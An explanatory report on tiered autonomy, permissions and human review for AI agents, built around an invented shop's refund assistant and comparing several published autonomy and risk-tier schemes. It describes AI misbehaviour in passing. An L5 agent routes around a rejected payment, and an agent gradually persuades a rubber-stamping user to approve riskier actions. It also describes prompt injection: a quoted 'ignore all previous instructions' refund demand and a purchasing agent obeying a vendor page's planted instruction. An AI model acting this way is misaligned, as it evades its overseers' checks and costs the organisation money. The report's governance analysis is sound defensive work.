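# Tiered autonomy for generative AI systems: permission levels, human review and prompt version control

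## Assistive tools, generative systems and agents: what is deployed in each case

Under tiered autonomy, an organisation sorts the actions an AI system can take into levels and decides how involved a person must be at each level. A customer-service system might look up orders on its own, need a clerk's approval to pay out money, and be unable to close accounts. With prompt version control, the organisation also records every change to the model's written instructions and restricts who may make one. Both practices matter most for generative AI, meaning models that produce open-ended text, code or images, now that companies connect these models to customer databases and payment systems.

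The things to be controlled depend on what the organisation has installed. Everyday labels are a poor guide to this, since many products are both "assistive" and "generative".

### A role and a technique

An assistive tool gives its output to a person, who decides what to do with it. A generative system produces open-ended output, regardless of how that output is used. Because "assistive" describes a role and "generative" a technique, a program that drafts emails for a clerk is both. A fraud score that a clerk weighs is only assistive, a chatbot that answers customers directly is only generative, and a fraud score used to cancel orders automatically is neither.

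The American Medical Association (AMA) similarly classifies medical software by role. *CPT Appendix S*, part of the AMA's code set for medical procedures, classes software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous according to its output and the part that output plays in care. The AMA deliberately leaves the term "AI" undefined there. It uses "assistive" more narrowly than usual, so software that derives a score or a classification counts as augmentative even if a doctor makes the decision. Below, "assistive" includes software that produces a score for a person to weigh.

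The usual technical contrast is between generative and predictive AI, which NIST, the US standards institute, treats as separate classes of system. A predictive model returns a number or a label from a set its developers fixed in advance.

A system's role depends on how it is deployed, not on the model. If a company lets a drafting program send its drafts without anyone reading them first, the program is no longer assistive, even though the model is unchanged.

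### Three deployment stacks

The deployment stack is everything around a model in use: its instructions, data sources, tools, filters, permissions, review screens and logs. To show how the stack grows, the table sets out three things that an invented online shop might install to handle refund claims.

| | Predictive tool | Drafting assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job in the shop | Rates each claim for fraud risk | Drafts a reply to the customer | Looks up the order, pays the refund, writes to the customer |
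| What goes in | Fixed fields, such as order value and past returns | Instructions, the customer's message, passages from the returns policy | The same, plus the results of its own earlier actions |
| What comes out | One of three labels | Text whose wording varies | Text, and requests to run tools |
| Who or what acts on it | A clerk | A clerk | Software, within set permissions; a clerk where an action needs approval |
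| Last chance to stop an error | When the clerk decides | When the clerk reads the draft | Before the tool runs; after that, someone has to reverse the action |

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The predictive tool consists only of a feed from the order database, the model, and a screen that shows the clerk "pay", "check" or "refuse". Because the tool has only three possible outputs, the shop can run last year's claims through the model and count how often each label was wrong. A mislabelled claim does no harm until the clerk acts on the label.

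The drafting assistant uses a large language model, which generates text in response to text. It needs several layers that the fraud rating did not. The first is the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. The developer or deployer sets part of it, called the system prompt, which goes to the model with every request. For the shop, it might read: "You answer refund enquiries for a kitchenware shop. Follow the returns policy. Do not promise a refund." In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes such instructions as natural-language commands that set a system's role, capabilities and constraints. The framework starts with the parts of a simple language-model application and then adds those of an agent.

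Prompts are often templates. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes a call-centre prompt with slots for the customer's first name, length of membership and usual complaints. The text that reaches the model therefore differs from customer to customer even when nobody has edited the template.

Another addition is retrieval, in which a search component finds passages relevant to the customer's message, here from the returns policy, and adds them to the request for the model to use. This helps with accuracy but also adds a source of error. If the search returns last year's policy, the draft will be well written but state the wrong deadline, and the error will come from the retrieved text rather than from the model or the system prompt.

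*Safeguarding large language models*, a survey by Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025), defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs and outputs and determines whether and how to intervene. It sits between the user and the model, and may block a text or replace it with a preset warning. The word is also used more broadly for any technical or procedural limit on what a system may take in, produce or do. OpenAI lists several types of guardrail, including classifiers that flag off-topic questions, filters for personal data and blocklists. None of these is fully reliable. Dong and colleagues say that the reliability of Llama Guard, a filter Meta built from a language model, is not guaranteed because its results depend on how well the underlying model interprets the categories.

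The remaining difference is that the wording varies. The same complaint can produce two different drafts on two different days, so the shop can't check every possible output before launch and has to test on samples. In live use, the clerk is the final check, since no draft leaves the shop until the clerk sends it. This safeguard is strong in principle, but it works only if the clerk reads each draft before sending it.

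### The refund assistant in three forms

The shop's refund assistant begins as this drafting tool. Later the shop lets it send its replies without a clerk, and later still it lets the assistant issue refunds itself, up to £50 each. The shop could use the same model at all three stages.

The replying assistant, which sends its own messages but makes no payments, falls between the usual categories. It is no longer an assistive tool, but it isn't an agent under the definition in OpenAI's *Building agents* either. That definition excludes chatbot-like systems that answer questions and requires an agent to be connected to other systems and take action through them. IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is.

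The definition matches the risk rather poorly here. The January 2026 edition of IMDA's framework lists sending communications, along with making payments, among the irreversible actions that may require a person's approval. Once a message promising a refund outside the policy reaches the customer, the shop will have to honour the promise or dispute it. The output filter used to screen replies before the clerk saw them, but it is now the only check before the customer reads them.

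Paying refunds doesn't strictly require an agent. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code fixes the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. The shop could write a workflow that classifies the message, fetches the order, and pays if the item cost under £50 and arrived within the last thirty days. This would be more predictable, and Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest design that works. But customers write about half-broken sets, gifts and parcels that went to a neighbour, and a fixed path handles such cases poorly. The refund assistant in its last form is an agent, meaning a generative system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, often over many steps.

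### How an agent pays a refund

A language model only produces output and cannot act directly on a payment system. A tool is a function that a developer has made available to the model, such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund". A tool call is structured output that names the tool and supplies its inputs. In Anthropic's interface, for instance, the tool call arrives as a separate block in the model's response. An ordinary program outside the model may or may not then run the function.

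Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked. The program sends her message to the model with the system prompt and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call to look up order 4471, and the program runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. The model then responds with a call to refund £38 on that order. The program checks that this is allowed, makes the payment and adds the confirmation to the conversation. Finally, the model writes a message to the customer without calling a tool, and the run ends. OpenAI describes the same loop for its developer kit and notes that runs also commonly end because of errors or a limit on the number of turns.

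Most of the new layers sit between the tool call and its execution. A permission is a setting outside the model that determines which tools may run, on what, and up to what amount. *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026), from the software development platform GitLab, recommends one of three settings for each tool: always allow, always ask, or always deny. In the shop, order searches always run, and so do refunds up to £50. A larger refund triggers an approval request, a message that asks a clerk to allow that one action. The assistant can never delete anything from the customer database. OpenAI also lists large refunds and order cancellations as actions that need a person's involvement, at least until the agent has earned some confidence.

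Writing "never refund more than £50" in the system prompt may not prevent a larger refund, because the customer's message also reaches the model as text and can contradict the rule. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message that tells the system to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender. A permission compares the refund amount with the limit, however the message is worded. In its case study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, IMDA likewise says organisations should enforce human approval through system-level controls where they can, since a model may "forget" a prompt-level rule and an attacker may get around it.

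A permission limits the size of a mistake but doesn't ensure that the action is right. A shop's limit on individual refunds can still allow a £38 refund to the wrong person, or two hundred refunds of £49 unless the shop also limits the daily total.

The program also needs credentials, the keys or passwords that the payment system accepts, and these limit what it can do separately from its permission settings. If the key can only issue refunds, a faulty permission setting can't let the assistant change prices. IMDA's January edition advises organisations to give an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and adds as a rule of thumb that users shouldn't be able to grant an agent more authority than they have themselves.

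A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. For the refund assistant, it could be a copy of the order database with no connection to the real bank, where developers can watch the assistant process hundreds of invented claims. Anthropic recommends extensive testing of this kind because an agent's errors can compound. For example, if a customer mistypes one digit of her order number and it matches somebody else's order, the agent refunds the wrong order and sends a normal confirmation email. The refund is under the limit, so nothing flags the error.

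The timing of checks also matters more for agents than for drafts. By default, OpenAI's developer kit runs its guardrails alongside the main agent and interrupts the run if one of them detects a breach. This is harmless for a draft reply, which is still on the clerk's screen, but a check that finishes a second after a refund has gone through is too late to prevent the loss. The guide also allows a high-risk tool to be held until the checks have finished, which looks like the better choice for anything that moves money.

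An agent's log records each tool call, its inputs, its result and the person on whose behalf the agent acted. How useful the log is depends on whom it names. The governance chapter of Manning's *The Six Level GenAI Governance Framework* contrasts two records of the same action, one under a shared account and one that names both the agent and the person it acted for. If the clerks and the assistant all issue refunds through a single shop login, nobody can tell afterwards which of them paid the wrong customer. A log won't stop the first bad refund, but it may well let someone find the pattern before many more are issued.

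### What has to be bounded

The shop turned the drafting assistant into the refunding one by removing the clerk who read each reply and then adding a payment tool. The first change increased what IMDA calls autonomy, the degree to which a system can decide how to pursue its goal. The second widened its action-space, the range of things it can do. If the shop had added the payment tool first and had a clerk approve every refund, the system would have had a wide action-space but very little autonomy. Most shops would probably be more comfortable with that system than with an unsupervised chatbot.

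An organisation has to use tools, permissions and credentials to limit what the system may do. It also has to decide who may change the instructions and who checks the work, whether a clerk beforehand or someone who reads the log afterwards. Control over the instructions is easy to overlook because editing a prompt looks like editing a help page. Yet IMDA makes autonomy depend mainly on the instructions and the level of human involvement.

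Suppose the refund assistant's system prompt tells it to pay "if the customer's photo shows the damage", and an employee who wants fewer complaints shortens this to "if the customer reports damage". The payment tool, the £50 limit and the rule about approval requests stay the same, but the assistant will now pay people it would have questioned the day before. An update by the model's vendor could cause a similar shift without any edit to the prompt. Manning's chapter lists these updates, along with prompt changes and new tools, among the reasons a live system changes after launch. A record of the prompt alone wouldn't show such an update, so some teams store each prompt in a release bundle with the model version, settings, tools and data sources they tested it with.

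## Scales for levels of autonomy

The shop's assistant became more autonomous when the clerk stopped reading each reply. A numbered scale is meant to help the shop work out how autonomous the assistant now is and what controls it needs without the clerk's review. Three scales that researchers proposed in 2025 and 2026 have five levels each, but the levels aren't interchangeable because each scale measures something different: the user's part in the work, the freedom an organisation grants, or the kind of job the system does.

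### Undersea vehicles and cars

Numbered levels of automation go back to marine engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its ten-level scale runs from an operator who does everything to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. The scale has only one dimension, so each machine has a single position on it.

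Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The shop could let its assistant find orders and examine photos unaided, have it suggest a decision, and leave the payment to a clerk. The paper also points out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A clerk who used to write replies and now checks them has a different job and can make different mistakes.

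The best-known scale is probably the one for cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, since one car may offer features at different levels. It also depends on the role the design gives the driver, not on what the driver actually does. For example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is still responsible for watching the road, even if they stop doing so.

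### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from what the user does while the agent works. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement. It distinguishes this from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Having few tools limits an agent's agency. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has high autonomy and little agency. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. IMDA's distinction between autonomy and action-space is very similar.

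Feng and colleagues describe one imaginary agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and computer, to show that the levels don't depend on the technology. The user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user plans the research, while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. In the middle of the scale, the agent writes the plan and asks the user which literature to explore further. At the highest level, the agent delivers a finished report that the user had no say in.

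The table gives the controls that they consider essential at each level, with the refund assistant fitted to each.

| Level and user's role | Controls the agent must have | The refund assistant at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user does the planning; the agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves | The clerk handles the claim and asks for a draft reply |
| L2, collaborator | User and agent can hand control to each other; both can see the progress so far | The assistant checks the order while the clerk judges the photo; the clerk can rewrite or take over any of it |
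| L3, consultant | Ways for the user to give detailed feedback, beyond a simple approval | The assistant runs the claim and asks the clerk how to treat a cracked kettle that was a gift |
| L4, approver | Approval requests for consequential actions, under conditions the user can adjust | The assistant pays up to £50 alone and asks a clerk to allow anything larger |
| L5, observer | An emergency off-switch | The assistant settles every claim, whatever its size; the clerk can read the log or shut the assistant down |

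L3 and L4 are easy to confuse, because at both levels the agent does most of the work and sometimes contacts a person. In the research example, the L4 agent picks a format for the report and asks the user to confirm it, while an L3 agent might ask what the user needs from the report. In the shop, an L4 agent might ask "Refund £70: yes or no?", while an L3 agent might ask "The box was opened a month ago. How do you treat these?" A clerk can answer the L4 question without reading the claim, but would find that much harder with the L3 question. However, L3 takes more of the clerk's time, and Feng and colleagues think L4 suits work with many lower-stakes decisions, a description that fits most refund claims fairly well.

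The table treats the clerk as the refunding assistant's user, which departs slightly from Feng and colleagues' definition. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the customer. She supplies the order number and the photo, so by their definition the user is heavily involved, but the shop would not want her to approve her own refund. The definition works well for a research assistant, where one person both requests the work and supervises it, but an organisation that deploys an agent to the public has to specify whose involvement it is counting.

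### Is autonomy a design decision?

The central claim in *Levels of Autonomy* is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and its environment. A very capable agent can still ask before every step, and a less capable one can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. For example, the refund assistant's three forms can all use the same model.

Developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, but in practice weak capability limits how much autonomy an agent can keep. A developer can make any agent, however capable, stop for human review. A developer can also remove those stops from a weak agent, but if a shop's assistant misjudges a third of its claims, the shop will soon have a clerk review them again. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy but argue that it need not determine it.

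But their proposed way of measuring autonomy blurs the separation. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it counts as L5. If not, the testers add approvals, then consultation, and so on, until the agent passes. The level is the least human involvement with which the agent succeeds. An agent could get the same level whether it failed the first round because its developer told it to wait for permission or because it wasn't good enough to do the tasks. The level alone would not distinguish these cases, though logs of what the user did might.

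The levels are also the basis for a proposed governance tool called an autonomy certificate, a digital document stating the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The body, which might be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run private tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers could then consult the certificate before connecting their own agents to the certified one.

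Renewal looks like the weak point. A change to the agent's specifications, including its prompt, can invalidate the certificate, so a shop that edits its prompt every week would have to renew every week. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates, but someone still has to decide which updates are minor. Removing the photo requirement from the refund prompt looks minor, and it wouldn't change the autonomy level because the clerk's role stays the same. The certificate could therefore remain accurate while the assistant became more lenient about refunds.

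### What a system can do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who all work for the oil company ExxonMobil, take the perspective of the organisation that deploys the agent. They compare an agent to an employee who can do a task but still needs a manager's signature. They say Feng and colleagues define the human roles clearly, but object that the five roles come with no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or the possible consequences of its mistakes.

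Their answer is to use two scales. The Autonomous Capability Level runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system able to run an entire operation. The Allowed Autonomy Level describes what the organisation permits:

- **A1, "hands on":** the agent performs a single bounded task when a person calls it.
- **A2, "instructions on":** the agent recommends, and people carry out the action.
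- **A3, "eyes on":** the agent carries out several steps under supervision. Each action needs approval, a way to reverse it, or some other means of limiting the harm.
- **A4, "mind on":** people set the goal and the limits but don't approve individual steps.
- **A5, "mind off":** people set policies, and the agent makes the decisions within them.

Reviewers rate a system's capability first, and that rating limits its autonomy level, so a C4 system can't go above A4. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable and choose a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the system needs a redesign. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

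They describe two systems that ExxonMobil has deployed, each one level below its ceiling. One finds gaps in data from drilling sensors, diagnoses the cause and starts a job to fill them. It rates C4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt data that other systems rely on. Its component agents each rate only C3. The higher rating comes from how they work together, so assessing them one at a time would set the ceiling too low. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but runs at A2, where it only advises, because installing wrongly sized equipment in a well is hard to undo.

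These deployments show that reviewers in a large company can use the framework to reach a decision and give reasons for it. They don't support Zheng and colleagues' claim that the framework is effective in managing risk, because the paper reports no error rates or incidents, and no comparison with the same system at another level.

Separate scales are probably most useful when the technology changes. If the shop's vendor releases a better model, the assistant may suddenly become more capable, but its permission stays at A3 until someone at the shop changes it. With a single scale, it is easy to treat the upgrade as permission for the assistant to do more on its own.

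Reviewers could still disagree about a system's level. The refund assistant pays up to £50 without approval, and the shop may not be able to get the money back. The assistant therefore belongs at A3 if the £50 limit counts as a way to limit the harm, and at A4 if it doesn't. Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers to assign similar systems the same level, but they leave the study of how these judgements vary to future work.

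### Adding the cost of being wrong

In ExxonMobil's scheme, the possible harm affects the choice of level. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) rates harm on a separate scale and uses the result to decide how much testing a system needs. Its autonomy levels are A0 (answering questions), A1 (drafting from sources, with a person editing), A2 (a workflow that uses tools), A3 (a multi-step agent with human checkpoints) and A4 (acting on other systems, with review afterwards). Its consequence tiers are C1 (internal and reversible), C2 (informs someone's judgement), C3 (alters records or decisions) and C4 (harm to customers or finances, or regulatory harm). These labels clash with ExxonMobil's, in which C stands for capability and A3 may mean something rather different.

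With *a* as the autonomy number and *c* as the consequence number, the testing intensity is

$$E = \left\lceil \frac{a + c}{2} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean "round up". At E1, people grade at least 100 units of output, such as sentences, for accuracy. E2 adds repeated runs, confidence intervals and a check that the graders agree. E3 adds a record of the system's steps, a limit on the cost of each successful task, and a measure of how often the system succeeds on all of several attempts at the same task. E4 adds deliberate attacks, independent validation and monitoring in live use.

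Suppose the shop rates its drafting assistant A1 for autonomy and C4 for consequence, because a wrong promise could cost customers or the shop money. The sum is five, and half of that, rounded up, gives E3. If the shop had considered only that the tool drafts and a clerk edits, it might have settled for E1. Ali and colleagues intend this result because a drafting tool in a high-stakes setting should be tested even if it "only drafts".

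The protection depends on how the shop chooses the tier. It seems safer to rate a draft by the harm it would do if it went out unread. The shop could instead rate it C2, because the clerk makes the decision and the draft only informs the clerk's judgement, and the result would drop to E2. This relies on the clerk to catch the errors.

Averaging the two numbers also means that no drafting tool can reach E4, however serious the consequences, because E4 takes a sum of at least seven. The formula therefore never requires running the full set of attacks on a drafting assistant, even though a customer's message can carry hostile instructions into a draft as easily as into a payment.

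Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, avoid this by rating a system on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and the scale of potential harm, and placing it in the top risk tier if it scores high on any one. They also adopt Feng's levels and place every L5 agent in that tier. The drawback is that the top tier fills up quickly. Being public-facing is enough for a high score, so the shop's assistant would reach the top tier even before it could pay anyone. The background calculator would also reach it.

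No one has properly tested whether the tiers in these schemes predict harm. Ali and colleagues ran a pilot on three workflows at a global bank, but they recorded no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and the pilot assessed the quality of the outputs rather than the grid. The formula is best treated as a sensible proposal.

### What a single number leaves out

The refunding assistant reads orders freely, pays small refunds on its own and needs approval for large ones. It is L4 on Feng's scale. An assistant that needed approval only above £5,000 would also be L4, so two shops could report the same level while one risked a hundred times as much on each payment.

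An assistant's level can even fall when it gains more power. When the shop's assistant could only send replies and had no way to pass a claim to a clerk, it was at L5. The shop then gave it a payment tool and had it request approval for refunds over £50, which lowered it to L4 although it could now spend money. The scale measures human involvement and treats tools separately, under agency, so the level is not a measure of danger.

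The older scales already allow separate levels for different parts of a system. Parasuraman and colleagues would rate finding an order and paying a refund separately, and SAE assigns a level to the feature in use rather than to the car. For an agent, the natural equivalent is a level for each action, which requires rules for sorting the actions. A single overall level is still useful as a summary, for example in an inventory of a company's systems, provided the list of actions is kept with it.

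The label "approver" means that the design asks a clerk to approve large refunds, but it doesn't show whether the clerk looks at them. If she presses "allow" on every request, the assistant is in practice close to L5, even though the shop's records still show L4. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" among their open questions, and worry that an agent with its own aims could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

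SAE's convention partly justifies the label. If drivers could shed their role by ignoring the road, nobody would be responsible for the car. The same would be true of a refund if a clerk could shed the role by not checking it. Basing the level on the design keeps the clerk responsible, as the shop intended. But the design is a poor basis for estimating losses, which depend on what the clerk actually catches. Ali and colleagues treat the reviewer as part of the system under test, and propose planting known errors in the work to see how many the reviewer finds. Their scheme would treat two shops with the same model but different review screens as different systems. That seems right, because people can easily slip into approving work out of habit.

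### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, the top level of the scale, because the risk to people grows as they give agents more control. The description of L5 in *Levels of Autonomy* helps explain this risk. Small errors can build up over many steps with nobody to correct them, and when the agent meets an obstacle, it keeps trying or finds a way around it. If the payment system rejects a refund, an L4 assistant asks a clerk, while an L5 assistant might look for another way to send the money, even if the rejection was the only sign that something was wrong.

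Feng and colleagues don't reply to Mitchell directly, but they concede that the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They still think careful development could be justified in two situations. One is where developers can demonstrate that people make the results worse, for instance because the material is too complex for the user to follow. The other is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

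The exception for closed environments is persuasive as long as the environment is closed. The exception for human error is weaker. Evidence that users spoil the work when they intervene is a reason to stop asking them about routine steps, but not obviously a reason to stop them from correcting the agent when something unusual happens. A user who can't follow the material may also not know when to press the off-switch, which is the only control she has at L5.

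A ban based on the level alone would still cover the harmless unattended calculator, and a developer could escape it by adding one approval button. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that can earn money by itself and one that needs a single click from its user to do so pose similar risks, though their levels differ. The objection to full autonomy is strongest where an agent has powerful tools and its actions are hard to reverse. If the shop let its assistant settle claims under £10 without a clerk, and capped the total at £200 a day, the assistant would have full autonomy over those claims, and the shop could lose at most £200 a day in payments.

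## Assigning actions to autonomy levels

An assistant that settles claims under £10 by itself and leaves the rest to a clerk works at two levels. The shop therefore needs to set a level for each kind of action, using a rule that two managers would apply in the same way. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a playbook for the US defence department's software teams, also assigns levels by task. Its levels run from 0, where the AI only gives advice, to 5, where it releases software by itself. A developer might use level 0 for a delicate rewrite of old code and then, in the same session, switch to level 2 for routine tests, letting the AI propose complete changes for a person to apply.

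The playbook recommends level 4 for routine updates to the outside components a program relies on. At that level, an agent submits the finished change and a person decides whether to merge it. The playbook recommends level 1 or 2 for analysing security weaknesses, so that a person checks every finding before acting on it. Teams above Impact Level 2 on the department's scale of data sensitivity should start at level 0 or 1 and stay there until they have tested their controls. These autonomy levels may change, since the working group behind the playbook is reviewing them.

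### Four criteria

Most schemes sort actions by some mixture of reversibility, the size of the possible harm, the sensitivity of the data and exposure to untrusted content.

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state before the mistake hurts anyone. A clerk can correct a wrong note on an order in seconds, but the shop has to ask a customer to return a refund she received by mistake, and nobody can unsend an email. IMDA also distinguishes reading data from writing it. The sensitivity of the data needs its own assessment because reading changes nothing but can still lead to a disclosure that can't be undone. For example, an assistant might open the wrong order and copy the delivery address into a reply.

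The harm from a mistake depends on how often it is repeated as well as how large it is. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that may reorder supplies worth up to 50,000 rupees at a time. One vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and buys at 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review. Each order is within the limit, but the forty together could total two million rupees.

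The catalogue page is untrusted content, meaning text that an outsider can write and the model will read. Exposure depends on everything the agent has read during the run, so a purchase is riskier after the agent reads a vendor's page than after it reads the firm's own stock list. The refund assistant can't avoid exposure, because every claim starts with a customer's message.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reserves unfamiliar and low-confidence actions for human review. These properties can vary between actions of the same type. The shop could let small refunds go through without review by default and still send an unusual one to a clerk, such as a £20 claim on an order that three people paid for.

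### A decision rule

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, sets out a rule for firms such as banks, whose regulators expect people to oversee important decisions. It sorts the coding tasks that a firm gives to AI agents, and doesn't cover what the finished software does in use. Each task gets four ratings:

- Regulatory impact (RI) is "strategic" if the code affects a function for which the regulator requires human oversight, such as credit approval, and "non-strategic" otherwise.
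- Customer proximity (CP) is "direct" if the code affects systems that customers use, "indirect" if it supports those systems, and "internal" if it does neither.
- Reversibility (RV) is "full", "partial" or "irreversible", depending on whether the firm can withdraw the released code without harm to customers.
- Data sensitivity (DS) is "personal", "business" or "public".

In Tier 1, the heaviest, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes anything and approves the release afterwards. In Tier 2 the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves the release. In Tier 3 the code goes live without approval, and monitoring alerts a person to anything unusual. The rule works through these conditions in order and stops at the first that holds:

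1. RI is strategic: Tier 1.
2. CP is direct: Tier 2.
3. CP is indirect and DS is personal: Tier 2.
4. CP is indirect and RV is irreversible: Tier 2.
5. Confidence in the ratings is below a threshold that the firm sets: Tier 1.
6. The code has a chain of dependencies leading to a strategic function: Tier 1 if the chain has one step, Tier 2 if it is longer.
7. Anything else: Tier 3.

In Kang's hypothetical bank, a change to the loan approval threshold is Tier 1, a new date filter for the mobile app is Tier 2, and retry logic for an internal build tool is Tier 3. A manager who disagrees with a tier assignment can see which condition produced it and dispute that condition.

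The order of the conditions can give a task lighter oversight when it becomes riskier on one of the four ratings, which Kang claims never happens. If the firm isn't confident in its ratings, an internal task passes conditions 2 to 4 and reaches condition 5, which puts it in Tier 1. A riskier, customer-facing task with the same doubtful ratings stops at condition 2 and gets the lighter oversight of Tier 2. The same happens to code one step away from a strategic function. Moving conditions 5 and 6 up to second and third place would fix both cases.

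Condition 7 is also too permissive. Kang describes Tier 3 as being for tasks rated low on every dimension, but the rule doesn't include the reversibility or data ratings for internal tasks, so a script that permanently deletes former employees' records could go live without approval. None of the ratings measures the amount of money involved. If the shop adapted the rule to its refund assistant, a clerk would have to approve every refund, whether for £5 or £5,000, because all of them would count as "direct".

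These faults are repairable and fairly easy to find because the rule is explicit. Whether the tiers work in practice is unknown. Kang estimates that they preserve 84–97% of the speed of unsupervised AI coding, but bases this on assumed shares of work and speeds for each tier, not on data from a firm using them.

### A points score

*ONRAMP-AI-VRAR* (Rahangdale, Schildkraut and Wadsworth, 2025) takes the other common approach, adding up points. The protocol covers psychotherapy in virtual or augmented reality, where AI adapts what the patient sees. A clinic rates its system from 0 to 3 on seven factors: clinical risk, data sensitivity, number of users, phase of deployment, AI autonomy, gaps in staff skills, and shortage of resources. The total is the Governance Tier Score. At 14 or more, the clinic needs a standing oversight board that meets quarterly. From 8 to 13, an existing ethics committee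 can provide the oversight. At 7 or less, clinicians use the protocol's checklists as part of ordinary supervision.

A system for patients at risk of suicide scores 3 for clinical risk. If it scores 0 on everything else, its total of 3 puts it in the lightest tier. Light oversight may be defensible in that extreme case, because the zeros describe an offline prototype that only advises well-trained staff. But a clinic might first score such a system when it is already in a pilot at one site (1 point) and decides for itself when to move a patient on to more distressing scenes (3 points). Its total would be 7, still in the lightest tier. A wellness app with no clinical risk and no autonomy can reach 14, and need the full board, by scoring 3 each for data, users, phase and staff skills and 2 for resources.

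Adding scores lets a low rating on one factor offset a high rating on another. This is reasonable for estimating how much work oversight will involve, since many users and sensitive data both add to it. It is a poor way to guard against a harm that one factor can cause alone. For example, having few users limits how many patients could be hurt, but not how badly a bad session could hurt any one of them.

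Rahangdale and colleagues seem to recognize the problem. They write that signs such as active suicidality raise the oversight tier, and they separately require human supervision of exposure scenes for such patients. But those signs can add at most three points to the score, and no single rating overrides the total when a clinic first assigns the tier. After that, a system in the lightest tier moves up one tier if any factor rises by a point or more, whatever the total. That rule catches a system whose risk grows, but it doesn't change the initial tier of one that starts with a 3 for clinical risk. A minimum level of oversight would help, such as a rule that any system with a 3 for clinical risk goes at least to the ethics committee. The ARC framework has the extreme version of this rule, in which one high rating is enough for the top tier. Rahangdale and colleagues call the protocol's four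 assessment tools prototypes that still need validation, and the score needs validation just as much.

A decision rule seems better for individual actions. A shop can write "never delete customer records without approval" as a condition, whereas with a score it would have to adjust the weights until deletion always ranked highest. Scores are more useful for ranking whole systems when an auditor has time for only a few.

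### Autonomous, notify, approve

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, an undated guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions are "autonomous". Medium-risk actions are "notify", meaning they go ahead and an operator is told. High-risk or irreversible actions are "approve". The page recommends AWS's own products for enforcing the tiers and reports no results from using them.

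"Notify" is useful where a person has time to undo the action. If the assistant changes the delivery address on an order that ships tomorrow, a clerk who sees the notice this afternoon can change it back. "Notify" suits refunds less well, because the customer may have the money by the time the clerk reads the notice.

Assigning an action to the "approve" tier has to depend on both whether it can be reversed and how much harm it could do. Taken literally, the tier would cover every message to a customer, since none can be unsent, and the shop would again have only a drafting assistant. IMDA's example of a critical step is a payment above a predefined amount, but the organisation has to work out that amount itself.

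### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *c* the cost of one review and *d* the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the shop pays *c*, and the errors that the reviewer misses still cost *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average. Review is cheaper when

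$$c + p(1-d)L < pL, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p \times d \times L > c$$

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads figures from financial documents. Under this condition, no single confidence threshold suits every field, because a wrong total may do far more harm than a wrong reference number.

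Suppose that 2% of the shop's refunds would be wrong, that a clerk catches 60% of those, and that each review costs £1 of her time. Review then saves more than it costs when 0.02 × 0.6 × *L* exceeds £1, which means for refunds above about £83. On these figures the shop's £50 limit is too low. It would be right if one refund in thirty were wrong, or if a review cost only 60p.

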